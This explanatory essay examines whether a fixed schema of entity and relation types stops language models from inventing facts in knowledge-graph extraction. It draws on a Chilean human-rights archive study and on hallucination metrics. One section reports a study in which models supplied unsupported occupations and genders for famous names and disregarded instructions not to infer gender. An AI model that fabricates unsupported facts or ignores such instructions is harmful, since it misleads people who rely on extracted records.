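# Does a fixed schema of entity and relation types stop language models from inventing facts?

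## How text is turned into typed facts

Information extraction turns written text into records that a database can store and search. For decades, programmers wrote extraction rules by hand or trained a separate program for each kind of fact they wanted. They now increasingly use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model writes the records out as text. The paper *Trallie* (2026) describes this shift.

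A language model that writes records can also write records of things that no document mentions. This is called hallucination, and a common remedy is to give the model a short list of the kinds of things and links it may record. For example, Díaz, Dunstan and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic knowledge-graph creation from historical documents*, fixed such a list for an archive on the Chilean dictatorship "to avoid excessive hallucination". Experiments can test whether this remedy works, but stating the question precisely requires some vocabulary.

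### One sentence, two ways of extracting it

Suppose a port town's archive contains this sentence, invented for this example: "In March 1931 Anna Keller, a clerk at the Halden Shipping Company, spoke at the dockers' meeting in Port Ellis."

The usual unit of extraction is the triple, a single fact written as subject, relation and object. A model given the sentence and asked only for triples might return (Anna Keller, was a clerk at, Halden Shipping Company) and (Anna Keller, spoke at, dockers' meeting). Here the model takes the relations from the wording of the sentence, which is called open extraction. Banko, Cafarella and colleagues (2007) introduced it in *Open Information Extraction from the Web* as an alternative to systems whose users had to name every relation in advance. Their program, TextRunner, made a single pass over nine million web pages without a list of relations. Its 11 million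 most probable tuples included more than a million concrete facts and about 6.5 million abstract assertions.

A model that chooses its own names for entities and relations can record the same fact in different ways. *Wikontic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "NYC located in USA" and "New York City in-country United States", which a database would treat as two separate facts. In the port archive, another page might mention "Miss Keller of Halden's". If the model recorded her or the company under a different name, a search for the company's staff would miss one of the two records.

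Closed extraction starts from an ontology, also called a schema: a fixed list of permitted entity types and relation types, with rules on which types each relation may join. An entity type is a kind of thing, such as Person. A relation type is a kind of link, such as "works for". A small ontology for the port archive could have four entity types (Person, Organisation, Event, Place) and five relation types:

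| Relation | Subject must be a | Object must be a |
|---|---|---|
| works for | Person | Organisation |
| took part in | Person | Event |
| took place in | Event | Place |
| has its seat in | Organisation | Place |
| lives in | Person | Place |

Under this ontology the same sentence comes out differently:

| Open extraction | Closed extraction |
|---|---|
| (Anna Keller, was a clerk at, Halden Shipping Company) | (Anna Keller, works for, Halden Shipping Company) |
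| (Anna Keller, spoke at, dockers' meeting) | (Anna Keller, took part in, dockers' meeting) |
| (dockers' meeting, was in, Port Ellis) | (dockers' meeting, took place in, Port Ellis) |
| (dockers' meeting, happened in, March 1931) | no permitted relation |

The closed version is tidier but omits Keller's job, her speech and the date, although some schemas keep such details as qualifiers attached to a triple. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (Bian, 2025) describes the same trade-off between the normalisation and consistency of schema-based methods and the adaptability and open discovery of schema-free ones.

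*Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (Josifoski, Sakota and colleagues, 2023) uses "closed" in a stricter sense, for extraction in which both the entities and the relations must come from an existing database. Anna Keller could then appear in a triple only if the database already had an entry for her. Díaz and colleagues count their method as closed although they fix only the types, and most of what follows concerns that looser sense.

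The two right-hand columns of the ontology table list each relation's domain, which is the type its subject must have, and its range, which is the type its object must have. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), the current draft of a web standard for describing triples, gives the example of an "author" relation with the domain Document and the range Person. Such a rule is called a type constraint, and the standard leaves open whether software uses it to reject bad triples. A checking tool may use the rule to find errors, an editing tool may use it to suggest values, and a reasoning program may use it to infer new facts. From the absurd triple (Port Ellis, works for, Halden Shipping Company), a reasoning program that did this would conclude that Port Ellis is a person.

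In a language-model pipeline, the model usually also decides what type each name has. Chepurova and colleagues built their pipeline on the ontology of Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, from which they took 2,464 relations. The model first extracts candidate triples freely and guesses the type of each subject and object. A search then finds the ten Wikidata types closest to each guess, and the model picks one. Next, the program lists the relations that Wikidata allows between the two chosen types, and the model picks one. A last step checks the finished triple against the relation's domain and range, but it relies on the types the model chose. If the model had labelled Port Ellis an Organisation, perhaps because the name resembles that of a port authority, the triple (Anna Keller, works for, Port Ellis) would pass.

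### The graph, the file and the score

Triples from many pages connect wherever they share an entity, forming a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent the relations between them. In the example, Anna Keller is a node with one edge to her employer and another to the meeting, which has an edge to Port Ellis. A historian can follow the path from Keller to the town without reading the page. Missing information needs no special treatment. Nobody recorded where Keller lived, so the graph has no "lives in" edge for her.

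A program that receives the model's output also needs the output in a set layout, which a different kind of schema, a JSON schema, can define. JSON is a common text format that stores data as named fields and their values, and a JSON schema is a file that lists which fields a record has and which values each may take. For the port archive, it could require three fields, "subject", "relation" and "object", and limit "relation" to the five permitted phrases. These rules express only part of the ontology. They would accept a record in which Anna Keller works for Port Ellis, because both names are strings of text.

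*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft of the format's specification, requires a validator to accept or reject an input using only the schema and the input itself. Any check against outside data is separate, and the archive page a record came from is outside data. A validator can therefore establish conformance, meaning that the output obeys the schema, but not support, meaning that the source text states or implies the fact.

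To score an extraction, an expert usually writes a reference list of the triples that the text supports, and a program compares the model's list with it. Say the reference list holds the three closed triples above, and the model returns these four:

- (Anna Keller, works for, Halden Shipping Company)
- (dockers' meeting, took place in, Port Ellis)
- (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis)
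- (Anna Keller, lives in, Port Ellis)

Precision is the share of the returned triples that are correct, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the reference triples that the model found, here 2 of 3, or 0.67, since it missed Keller's part in the meeting. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57, and is high only when both are high. The last two triples on the list are inventions, although they satisfy every rule of the ontology. The company may have had its office elsewhere, and Keller may have travelled to the meeting.

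Precision also depends on how complete the reference list is, because a supported fact that the expert left out counts as an error. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023), a test set for extraction under an ontology, guards against this by scoring only relations that occur in the reference triples. This is reasonable, but in this example it would exclude both invented facts and raise precision to 2 out of 2.

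### Four places where a schema can act

A pipeline can apply its schema at four points, and claims about "using an ontology" often leave open which of them is meant.

- As text in the prompt, the schema is an instruction, which makes permitted types and relations more likely without ruling the others out.
- As a block on tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), it removes every continuation that would break the format, so that, as OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises, the model cannot omit a required field or write a value outside a fixed set.
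- As a check afterwards, it sorts finished triples into those that conform and those that do not, and the pipeline then drops, repairs or flags the misfits.
- As a closed list of values, it limits the names themselves, as when Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues (2021), in *GenIE*, let a model generate only entities and relations from a predefined set.

Many systems combine these devices. *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) surveys pipelines that put a fixed ontology in the prompt to control drift, and others that check the model's candidates against a schema and remove duplicates. The combination a system uses affects how its results should be read, because the four devices exclude different things. A model with the port ontology in its prompt can still write a relation outside it, such as "was a clerk at". A block on tokens prevents this,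 but the model can still put any name in the subject and object fields. Only a closed list of names prevents that, and it still lets through (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis) if both names are on the list.

### Why a model adds to a document

A language model can write things that are not on the page it was given because of how it produces text. In the standard formula, given by Jelodar and colleagues, the probability of an output y for a prompt C is the product, over all tokens in y, of P(yₜ | C, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎), the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens already written. The archive page is part of C and greatly shifts these probabilities, usually towards what the page supports. But no term in the formula separates words that the page supports from words that merely fit. Once a model has written "Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in", the only town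 on the page is a very likely next word, whether or not the page says the company is based there. Training also shapes these probabilities, so a well-known name can lead the model to add biographical details it learned in training.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured how often models label a person using what they already know about that person instead of the text. They put the names of 995 well-known public figures into short texts about ordinary people, such as someone who had recently joined a community choir. Three models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, choosing from fixed options that included "cannot determine". The models also labeled the same texts with made-up names. Where the text gave no evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9%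 and the country in 6.8%, and it never did so for the made-up names. For example, it concluded that Sheryl Crow works in entertainment from a sentence saying that she likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. Of Luna's unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time on those three fields, so not all current models do this. But all three models inferred gender from first names, for both famous and made-up people, even though the instructions told them not to. Luna did so for about a third of all names, Claude for about 14% and Gemini for about 7%. The models could do this without remembering anything about the person, by using the gender usually associated with the name. All of these unsupported labels were values the schema allowed, even though it also included an option for missing evidence.

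This problem did not occur when the text contradicted a model's stored knowledge. When a text described someone with a famous name as a plumber in Winnipeg, no model substituted facts about the famous person. Half of the contradicting texts stated the attribute outright, and the other half conveyed it through cues such as a birth year. *Task Matters* (2025), by contrast, described models as often favouring their own knowledge over a conflicting text, though Wang and Song's texts were short. For extraction, the concern is therefore missing information that a reader might expect a page to contain. An ontology is partly a list of such information. For example, "has its seat in" is a sensible relation for an archive of companies, but the Keller page gives no seat.

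### The question in a form that an experiment can answer

Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues set two requirements for an extraction system that are easy to confuse. It should follow the ontology, and it should be faithful to the sentence rather than to anything the model may have learned in training. To claim that a schema prevents hallucination is to claim that enforcing the first requirement ensures the second. We can test this by running the same model on the same documents with and without the schema, then comparing the share of extracted facts that are fabricated and the number of facts missed.

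The question should also cover the true facts a schema loses, because a schema can prevent inventions simply by leaving out relations. Deleting "has its seat in" and "lives in" from the port ontology would remove both inventions, but also every true statement of an address in the rest of the archive. Recall will reflect this loss only if the reference list stays the same for both runs and covers what the text supports. If the expert lists only the facts that the smaller ontology can express, the addresses no longer count as missed.

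Studies that compare pipelines with and without an ontology do not always measure fabrication. Chepurova and colleagues ran their pipeline with and without its ontology step on 80 questions whose answers require several linked facts, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With the step, 96.5% of the triples conformed to Wikidata's rules, compared with 15.2% without it. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the graph for 96.2% of the questions with the step and 97.5% without it. When they also discarded the triples that still broke the rules, the figure was 93.8%. The margins of error are around two points, so any loss of coverage was small. The large gain in conformance does not establish whether the share of invented triples fell, rose or stayed the same.

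## The archive project that used an ontology to prevent hallucination

In the Chilean study, Díaz and colleagues openly say they used an ontology to prevent hallucination. They worked with Memoria Viva, a digital archive on the crimes of the Pinochet dictatorship (1973–1990). The archive belongs to an organisation that Chilean refugees and human rights activists started in London. The researchers wanted historians to be able to look up a person or place directly in a graph, instead of searching document by document. A false link in that graph could place a named officer at a killing.

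The archive project's team write in their abstract that they ground the language model in a simple ontology "to prevent hallucination". In the body of the published paper, they use a weaker phrase, "to try to reduce the hallucinations". They don't define hallucination or count cases of it.

### Four entity types and seven relations

The entity types are Individual, Organisation, Event and Location. Each of the seven relations accepts one type of subject and one type of object:

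| Relation | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| is related to | Individual | Organisation |
| is related to | Individual | Event |
| was present at | Organisation | Location |
| is part of | Organisation | Organisation |
| is related to | Organisation | Event |
| occurs at | Event | Location |
| is contained in | Location | Location |

The researchers kept these relations broad to avoid losing valuable information. "Individual is related to event" covers the victim of an arrest, the officer who made it, a witness and the judge who later investigated. For links between individuals and organisations, the model also has to choose a "nature" from "affected by", "member", "chief" and "other". A record that wrongly listed a regiment's prisoner as a member would still satisfy every rule in the table.

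### From page to graph

A program first cuts each document into fragments of 5,000 characters, around 800 words, overlapping by 500 characters at each end. Díaz and colleagues tried five lengths between 1,000 and 15,000 characters. They write that with very short fragments, the model may fail to identify what to look for and may produce "forced or incorrect results". With very long ones, it may list only some of what is there. They mention forced results only here, and they attribute them to fragment length.

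For each fragment, the program then sends one prompt per entity type to GPT-4o mini and falls back on the larger GPT-4o if the small model stalls. The prompts contain no worked examples. The prompt for individuals describes a JSON record with a first name, a last name, a role, a one-sentence summary and a reference to the part of the document that mentions the person.

Seven more prompts extract relations. The prompt that links individuals to organisations, for example, contains the fragment and two numbered lists, one of the individuals and one of the organisations that the model has just found. The model answers with pairs of numbers. In effect, the program builds a small closed list for each fragment. This keeps out relations whose subject or object the model never extracted, or that join the wrong types. Like any closed list, it still lets through false pairings of real entities. It can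 also let through a relation between an individual and an organisation that the model invented in the earlier extraction.

Next the program looks for duplicates. If the name and surname in one record match or form part of those in another, it treats the two individuals as the same person, and a language model merges the records. A father and son who share a first name and surname could therefore be combined into one person.

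Rules then delete circular links from the graph, such as those that make two organisations each part of the other, and containment links between places that break the order country, city, street, building. They also delete links that follow from others. For example, if an event occurred in a street and the street lies in a city, the graph does not need a separate link from the event to the city. One of these rules concerns individuals' presence at locations, which is not one of the seven relations.

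Early trials showed that the model sometimes confused organisations with locations. When the same name appears as both, the program keeps the type with the more detailed record, or both types if the records are equally detailed. Keeping both is sensible for a police station, which is both an institution and a building, but it weakens the type constraints for that node, which can now be used wherever either type is allowed.

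The last rules merge events so that the graph holds only one event per place and date, and each person takes part in only one event per date. In the port archive from the previous section, suppose Anna Keller spoke at the dockers' meeting in Port Ellis and went to a concert in the next town on the same evening. The program would merge the two into a single event with two locations, linking everyone at the concert to the dockers' meeting. The merged node keeps both summaries, so a careful reader could tell the events apart, but a search for people at the meeting would also return the concert audience.

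Every entity and relation has references to the documents it came from, so a historian can open the page and check. The model fills in these references itself, which means they can be wrong too.

The researchers ran the pipeline on about 40,000 pages. It produced more than 50,000 entities and 100,000 relations in about two hours, for roughly $30.

### The test against an expert's list

To measure quality, a domain expert built a reference graph by hand from about 7,500 words of the archive. At a few hundred words per page, that is less than a tenth of one percent of the material the pipeline processed. The texts concern Lonquén, where bodies were found during the dictatorship. The expert listed 121 entities, and Díaz and colleagues compared them with the pipeline's entities for the same texts. The last two columns of the table give the precision and recall calculated from the counts of matched,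 extra and missing entities.

| Type | Expert's list | Matched | Extra | Missing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 51 | 47 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Organisation | 16 | 14 | 21 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Location | 16 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Event | 38 | 18 | 3 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| All | 121 | 93 | 30 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The pipeline did best on individuals. The two it missed were spouses of detained people, and the documents mention each spouse only once. Unlike the other three rows, this row's counts do not add up, since 47 matched and 2 missing make 49, but the expert listed 51. If the pipeline also missed the remaining two, recall falls to 47 out of 51, or 0.92, which changes little.

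The 21 extra organisations outnumber all those on the expert's list. Díaz and colleagues call this a slight problem and attribute it to duplicates. When a document mentions a police division that detained someone and later names the officer who led it, the pipeline may create two nodes for the same division, one for the division that detains people and another for the division under that officer.

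The pipeline missed more than half of the expert's events. The expert had recorded the steps of a detention separately, including the order of the arrests and the vehicles, while the pipeline tended to combine them into one or two events. The researchers present this as a difference in granularity and write that the automatic graph captures "the big picture" just as well. The rules that merge events by date, place and person also combine events, so the model may have extracted some of the missing ones before the clean-up. The order in which soldiers took people away may be exactly what a court or a family is looking for.

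### Extra entities and invented ones

An extra entity is one that the pipeline returned and the expert did not list. The study gives good reasons not to read the 30 extras as hallucinations. A second node for the same police division is a duplicate of something real. For locations, the pipeline often recorded both the street and the city where the expert had noted only the city, and the street is in the text. An expert working through 7,500 words will also overlook some entities.

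Going by the table, the pipeline could therefore have fabricated anywhere from none of the 123 entities, if every extra is a duplicate or a finer detail, to 30 of them (24%), if every extra is an invention. Díaz and colleagues explain how extras arise but do not sort the 30 by cause.

A matched entity can also contain invented facts. The comparison only checks whether both graphs have a node for a given person, so he still counts as a match if the model made up his role or wrote something false in his summary. The result for individuals is good evidence that the pipeline did not invent people on these pages, but not that the details it recorded about them are accurate.

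The matching has its own weakness, because a language model decided which nodes corresponded. In the study's preprint, Díaz and colleagues print the prompt they used. They asked the model for entities that might represent "totally or partially the same information" and added that one node may group several nodes from the other list. Two nodes for one police division should therefore both match the expert's single entry, so neither would count as extra. A merged detention should likewise match each step the expert listed, so none would count as missing. Yet the researchers attribute the extra organisations to duplicates and the missing events to merging. Perhaps the model did not follow its instructions, or a later count allowed only one match per node. The explanations may also cover fewer cases than the paper suggests. A person could have settled this in an afternoon by checking the 30 extras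 against the source.

### Relations without scores

All these figures are for entities. There are none for relations, although most of the ontology's rules concern them. Díaz and colleagues explain that the expert was still resolving conflicts over some of the relations, and they defer the scores to the "camera-ready version", the final text that goes to the publisher. The published paper still contains that sentence and doesn't include the scores.

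Scoring the pipeline's relations against the expert's would have been hard in any case. Where the expert links an event directly to a city, the pipeline links the event to a street and the street to the city, then deletes the direct link as redundant. A simple comparison would count one missing relation and two extra ones, even though the two graphs agree.

Several of the same researchers now work on a larger project, NuestramemorIA, which applies AI to documents, photographs and recordings from the dictatorship. Its home page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Chile's Historical Memory*, gives one accuracy figure, 95% for "verifiable query systems" on the case of Orlando Letelier, the exiled former minister whom the dictatorship's agents murdered in 1976. That figure is for a system that answers queries, so it can't replace the missing relation scores.

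The group now emphasises other safeguards. Hugo Rojas, a co-author of the 2024 study, describes two in an interview, NuestramemorIA's *Hugo Rojas* (2026): people validate the system's output, and its reports cite the documents they draw on. He does not mention an ontology. Fonck's *Inteligencia artificial y reconstrucción histórico-jurídica* likewise describes using interviews with legal experts to check the findings of a study of court files on the Comando Conjunto, one of the dictatorship's repressive units.

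### The other guards in the pipeline

Even a very low rate of invention would not have shown that the ontology was responsible, because the pipeline contains several other devices that could reduce invention:

- The prompt for individuals offers an escape value, a permitted answer that means "not stated". If the document does not give a person's role, the model is to write "unspecified".
- The same prompt admits only an "individual person with first and last name", which keeps out vague figures such as "a soldier" or "the neighbour".
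- The model must imagine a detailed explanation of why each individual qualifies, and ignore the find if the explanation is "not 100% convincing".
- The researchers chose the fragment length partly to avoid forced answers.
- Relations can only join entities from the numbered lists.
- The clean-up deletes links that form circles or put a country inside a street.

The escape value, the condition on names, the instruction to drop weak finds and the fragment length would all work in a prompt without fixed types, as would the numbered lists with small changes. The study's best result is its perfect precision for individuals. The prompt for that entity type, the only one of the four that the paper prints, has three of these guards. The condition on names alone could explain much of the precision, since a full name is easy to copy from a page and its absence is easy to notice.

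The paper's only relation prompt is more permissive. It instructs the model to find individuals related to an organisation "somehow", with no instruction to discard unconvincing finds. The value "other" means that some link exists, so the model can't use it to express doubt about whether there is one. The prompt would do little to stop a model that tends to link a man to a regiment because they appear on the same page.

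The ontology's type constraints also do not apply to the one-sentence summaries that the model writes in its own words for each entity and relation. The full archive has about 150,000 of these. Historians have to read them because the relations are so broad. "Individual is related to event," for example, does not show whether the person was arrested or made the arrest. By keeping the relations general, the researchers moved much of the factual content into a field where the model can write anything.

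### An experiment that could test the claim

A fair test would run the pipeline on the same fragments, with the same model, in four versions: with the ontology and the other guards, with the ontology alone, with the guards alone, and with neither. In the versions without the ontology, the model would still return records in the same JSON layout and choose relations from numbered lists, but it would name the types and relations itself. It would also need to make the same number of passes over each fragment. Otherwise the versions with the ontology would be more thorough simply because they use eleven separate prompts.

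An expert would then compare each entity, relation and summary with its source passage and mark whether the passage supports it, without knowing which version produced it. All four versions need the same reference list, which should include facts that the ontology cannot express. Some pages should leave out information that the ontology has a relation for, such as a document that names a regiment but not its location.

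Both the share and the number of fabricated relations matter. Suppose the version with guards alone returned 400 relations, 40 of them fabricated, and adding the ontology reduced this to 200 relations, 20 of them fabricated. The number of fabrications would have halved, but so would the output, and a historian who picked a relation at random would still have a 10% chance of picking a fabricated one. It would help to compare this result with a fifth list, produced by a program that removes from the 400 relations any that the ontology cannot express. If that list also contained about 200 relations and 20 fabrications, putting the ontology in the prompt would have done no more than filtering the output afterwards. If it contained 35 fabrications, the ontology would have changed what the model writes.

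The Lonquén texts would be slightly too short for this. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fabricated share from 10% to 5%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 435 facts from each version, and more if errors cluster within documents. The pipeline returned 123 entities for Lonquén, so the total would be about 370 facts if there were twice as many relations as entities, as there are in the full archive.

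Computing would cost very little, about two cents per run over thirty pages at the study's own rate. Most of the work would be the expert's, since judging four versions at one minute per fact would take about 29 hours.

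## What counts as a fabricated fact, and how it is counted

An expert who checks extracted triples against their source passages needs to mark truth, meaning that a triple is correct about the world, separately from conformance to the schema and support from the passage. A triple can be true even if the passage does not mention it, or false because it repeats a mistake in the passage.

### Six triples from the port archive

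The page about Anna Keller places the dockers' meeting in Port Ellis. Suppose that the reporter confused two harbours, and the meeting really took place in the next town along the coast. Suppose also that a second page mentions a rise in the Cunard Line's freight rates, and that a third reports that the Harbour Board turned down Keller's application for a post. A model might extract these six triples:

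| Case | Triple | Conforms | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-typed but unsupported | (Halden Shipping Company, has its seat in, Port Ellis) | yes | no | unknown |
| Supported but false | (dockers' meeting, took place in, Port Ellis) | yes | yes | no |
| True but recalled from training | (Cunard Line, has its seat in, Liverpool) | yes | no | yes |
| Supported but outside the schema | (dockers' meeting, happened in, March 1931) | no | yes | yes |
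| Fair inference | (Anna Keller, took part in, dockers' meeting) | yes | yes | yes |
| Distorted relation | (Anna Keller, works for, Harbour Board) | yes | no | no |

The wrong town is the reporter's error. If a model silently corrected it, the database would be more accurate, but a historian who checked the page would find a different town.

The same historian would find nothing about Liverpool on the Cunard page, although the company did have its headquarters there in 1931. A fabricated fact is a statement that the model presents as extracted or known without support from the source or any other evidence available to it. In extraction, it makes sense not to count the model's memory as evidence, because nobody can check it. The Liverpool triple is then a fabricated extraction, even though it is true. True cases like this are still worth recording separately, since they do less harm than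 false ones.

Convention partly determines how far an inference may go. Anyone who speaks at a meeting takes part in it, so a triple recording a speaker as a participant is safe. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule for longer inferences in *GRID*, a system that builds graphs from reports on cyberattacks. The text must support every step, and the subject must stay the same throughout. Under this rule, Keller's speech at a meeting in Port Ellis would support a triple placing her in the town that day, but not one giving her employer's address.

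All three unsupported triples conform to the ontology, and the page supports the only triple that does not conform. Enforcing the ontology on this list would therefore remove a supported triple and keep all three unsupported ones. The list is artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Hallucination researchers have their own terms for these differences, and those terms have changed several times. "Hallucination" first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) then studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted any span of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, but excluded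 paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article.

Maynez and colleagues divided these spans by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, an article named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival for mayor of London, and one system's summary called him the "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, as when another system added that the election was in 2016. The year was correct, so they also called this a factual hallucination. They were willing to accept such additions if they improved the summary.

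Their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. So with the small models of 2020, a claim that wasn't in the document was nearly always false. This no longer holds in every setting. In Wang and Song's experiment with famous names, almost all of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person, so a count of false statements would have left those out.

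A widely cited 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions. Intrinsic hallucinations were those that contradicted the source, and extrinsic ones were those that could not be verified from it. Another 2023 survey, by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *GRID*), replaced the two terms with "faithfulness" and "factuality", which correspond roughly to support and truth.

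Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, object that this mixes up hallucination with factuality. They judge factuality against an outside authority, but define hallucination only by what the model had access to. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input or are not supported by it, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. A model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, although the answer is out of date. But if a document puts the 2024 Games somewhere else and a user asks what the document says, "Paris" is a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality in the same way.

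The three unsupported triples from the port archive fall into different classes under these definitions:

| Triple | Maynez and colleagues (2020) | Ji's survey (2023) | Bang and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden has its seat in Port Ellis | intrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic, arguably also extrinsic |
| Cunard has its seat in Liverpool | extrinsic, factual | extrinsic | intrinsic |
| Keller works for the Harbour Board | intrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |

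The Halden triple is an intrinsic hallucination under the 2020 definition because it joins two names from the page. Under the 2023 definition, it is extrinsic because the page does not contradict it. Bang and colleagues' definition makes it intrinsic again because the page does not support it. However, the triple also fits their description of extrinsic hallucination, since the page can neither support nor refute it and the training data contain nothing about an invented company.

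None of these three schemes counts the other triples as hallucinations. The 2023 faithfulness and factuality scheme could count two of them. The triple with the wrong town is factually wrong, and the triple with the date breaks an instruction to use only the listed relations, which the scheme classes as unfaithful. A schema that excluded the date would therefore reduce "hallucination" in this sense by removing a fact stated on the page.

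Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions by having researchers state their assumptions. An evaluation must specify which source defines the truth, how much of it the model can see, and what takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage defines the truth, but not if the real world does.

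Read literally, this definition would not count the Halden triple as fabricated, because nobody knows whether the triple is true. An evaluator can avoid this in two ways. One is to treat the page as a complete account, so that whatever it omits is false, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about summarising a news article. The other is to judge the claim implicit in any extraction, that the page supports the triple, which is plainly false here. The second is better for a historical archive, because no page is a complete account of a shipping company.

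### The Text2KGBench metrics

*Text2KGBench*, the 2023 test set for extraction under an ontology, has separate measures for conformance and hallucination. The model receives a sentence, an ontology and an example, and returns triples. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues then calculate four shares of the returned triples:

- **Ontology conformance (OC)** is the share whose relation is on the ontology's list. In this version, domains and ranges play no part.
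- **Subject hallucination (SH)** is the share whose subject appears neither in the sentence nor among the ontology's entity types.
- **Object hallucination (OH)** is the same share for objects.
- **Relation hallucination (RH)** is the share whose relation is not on the ontology's list.

To check subjects and objects, a program reduces words to their stems, so that "Americans" matches "America", and then looks for the name as a string within the sentence. Relations must match the list exactly.

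If T is the set of returned triples and R the list of permitted relations, then

OC = (number of triples in T with a relation in R) / (number of triples in T)

RH = (number of triples in T with a relation not in R) / (number of triples in T)

Every triple falls into exactly one of these groups, so RH = 1 − OC, as Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues note. A pipeline that deletes triples with unlisted relations, or stops the model from writing them, therefore has a relation hallucination rate of zero by definition, for any text and any model, even if the model ignores the sentence it was given.

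The other two measures compare the output with the sentence, but only one name at a time. A program that picked two names from a sentence at random and joined them with a random relation from the ontology would score perfectly on all four measures. For example, (Port Ellis, works for, Anna Keller) would pass. The metrics flag two of the six triples from the port archive. They correctly flag Liverpool, which is not on the page, but they also flag the date of the meeting, even though it is on the page. They pass the invented seat of the Halden company and Keller's job at the Harbour Board.

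The published examples include real cases of the same kinds. Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time, extracted San Francisco as the setting of *American Born Chinese* from a sentence that calls the book a graphic novel by Gene Luen Yang. The sentence mentions no place, so the metric flags the object. The model also extracted a triple about Hermann Göring's membership from "Schreck was a founding member of the Sturmabteilung", and the metric flags the subject. Göring did command the Sturmabteilung in the 1920s, so the model may have recalled something true. The triple also used the relation "member of political party", although the Sturmabteilung was the Nazi party's paramilitary wing. A check on the relation's range could have caught this, but the conformance score ignores ranges.

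Two other errors show that the metrics can miss a wrong triple or flag a supported one. A sentence reported that the film *Aparajito* won the Golden Lion at the Venice Film Festival, and the model recorded the festival as the award. The triple passes because both names are in the sentence and the relation is on the list. For a Disney cartoon, the model wrote "directed" where the ontology has "director", so the triple counts as a relation hallucination even though the sentence supports it. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues also noticed false alarms when a model expanded an abbreviation. If the sentence has "NATO" and the model writes "North Atlantic Treaty Organization", the program does not find the name.

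They describe their metrics as measuring intrinsic hallucination and leave the extrinsic kind for future work. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, the metrics come closer to measuring extrinsic hallucination and leaving out the intrinsic kind. San Francisco is extrinsic because it comes from outside the sentence, and the *Aparajito* error is intrinsic because it misuses what is in the sentence.

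The baseline results are now mainly of historical interest. Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B had conformance scores between 0.83 and 0.93 across the benchmark's test sets, which means most of their triples used a permitted relation. Precision was 0.32 to 0.42 for Vicuna and 0.22 to 0.33 for Alpaca-LoRA, so fewer than half of the scored triples matched the reference list.

Vicuna's precision was 0.31 with both the book ontology and the culture ontology, although 92% of its triples conformed to the first and only 59% to the second. This is not a controlled comparison, because the sentences differ between the two and precision leaves out triples whose relation does not occur in the reference list. Still, the conformance scores would have been a poor guide to which graph to trust.

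Some of the measured hallucination came from the test sentences. The full set includes sentences such as "The film was also nominated for Academy Award for Best Picture", whose reference triple names the film *Working Girl*. To match that triple, a model would have to supply a subject that isn't in the sentence. On a smaller set, with such sentences removed, Vicuna's subject hallucination fell from 0.17 to 0.11.

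### A manual audit of 64 relations

Human readers can make distinctions that the string checks cannot. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, inspected the output of TRACE-KG, a system that builds its schema from the documents instead of starting with a fixed one. They used 25 articles from a benchmark that tests whether a graph preserves an article's facts. For each of 375 facts, a program retrieves part of the graph and a language model checks whether that part supports the fact.

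The researchers sampled 32 relations from successful checks and 32 from failed ones. They compared the subject, relation and object of each with the passage the system cited, making 96 judgements per group. They called an element over-generalised if it was correct but less specific than the passage, distorted if the passage contained it with a different meaning, and hallucinated if it had no basis in the passage.

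| Sample | Grounded | Over-generalised | Distorted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful checks | 88 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Failed checks | 77 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Even among the failed cases, only 4.2% of elements were hallucinated, while 15.6% were distorted or over-generalised. Nine of the 32 relations in these cases were not fully grounded, compared with five subjects and five objects.

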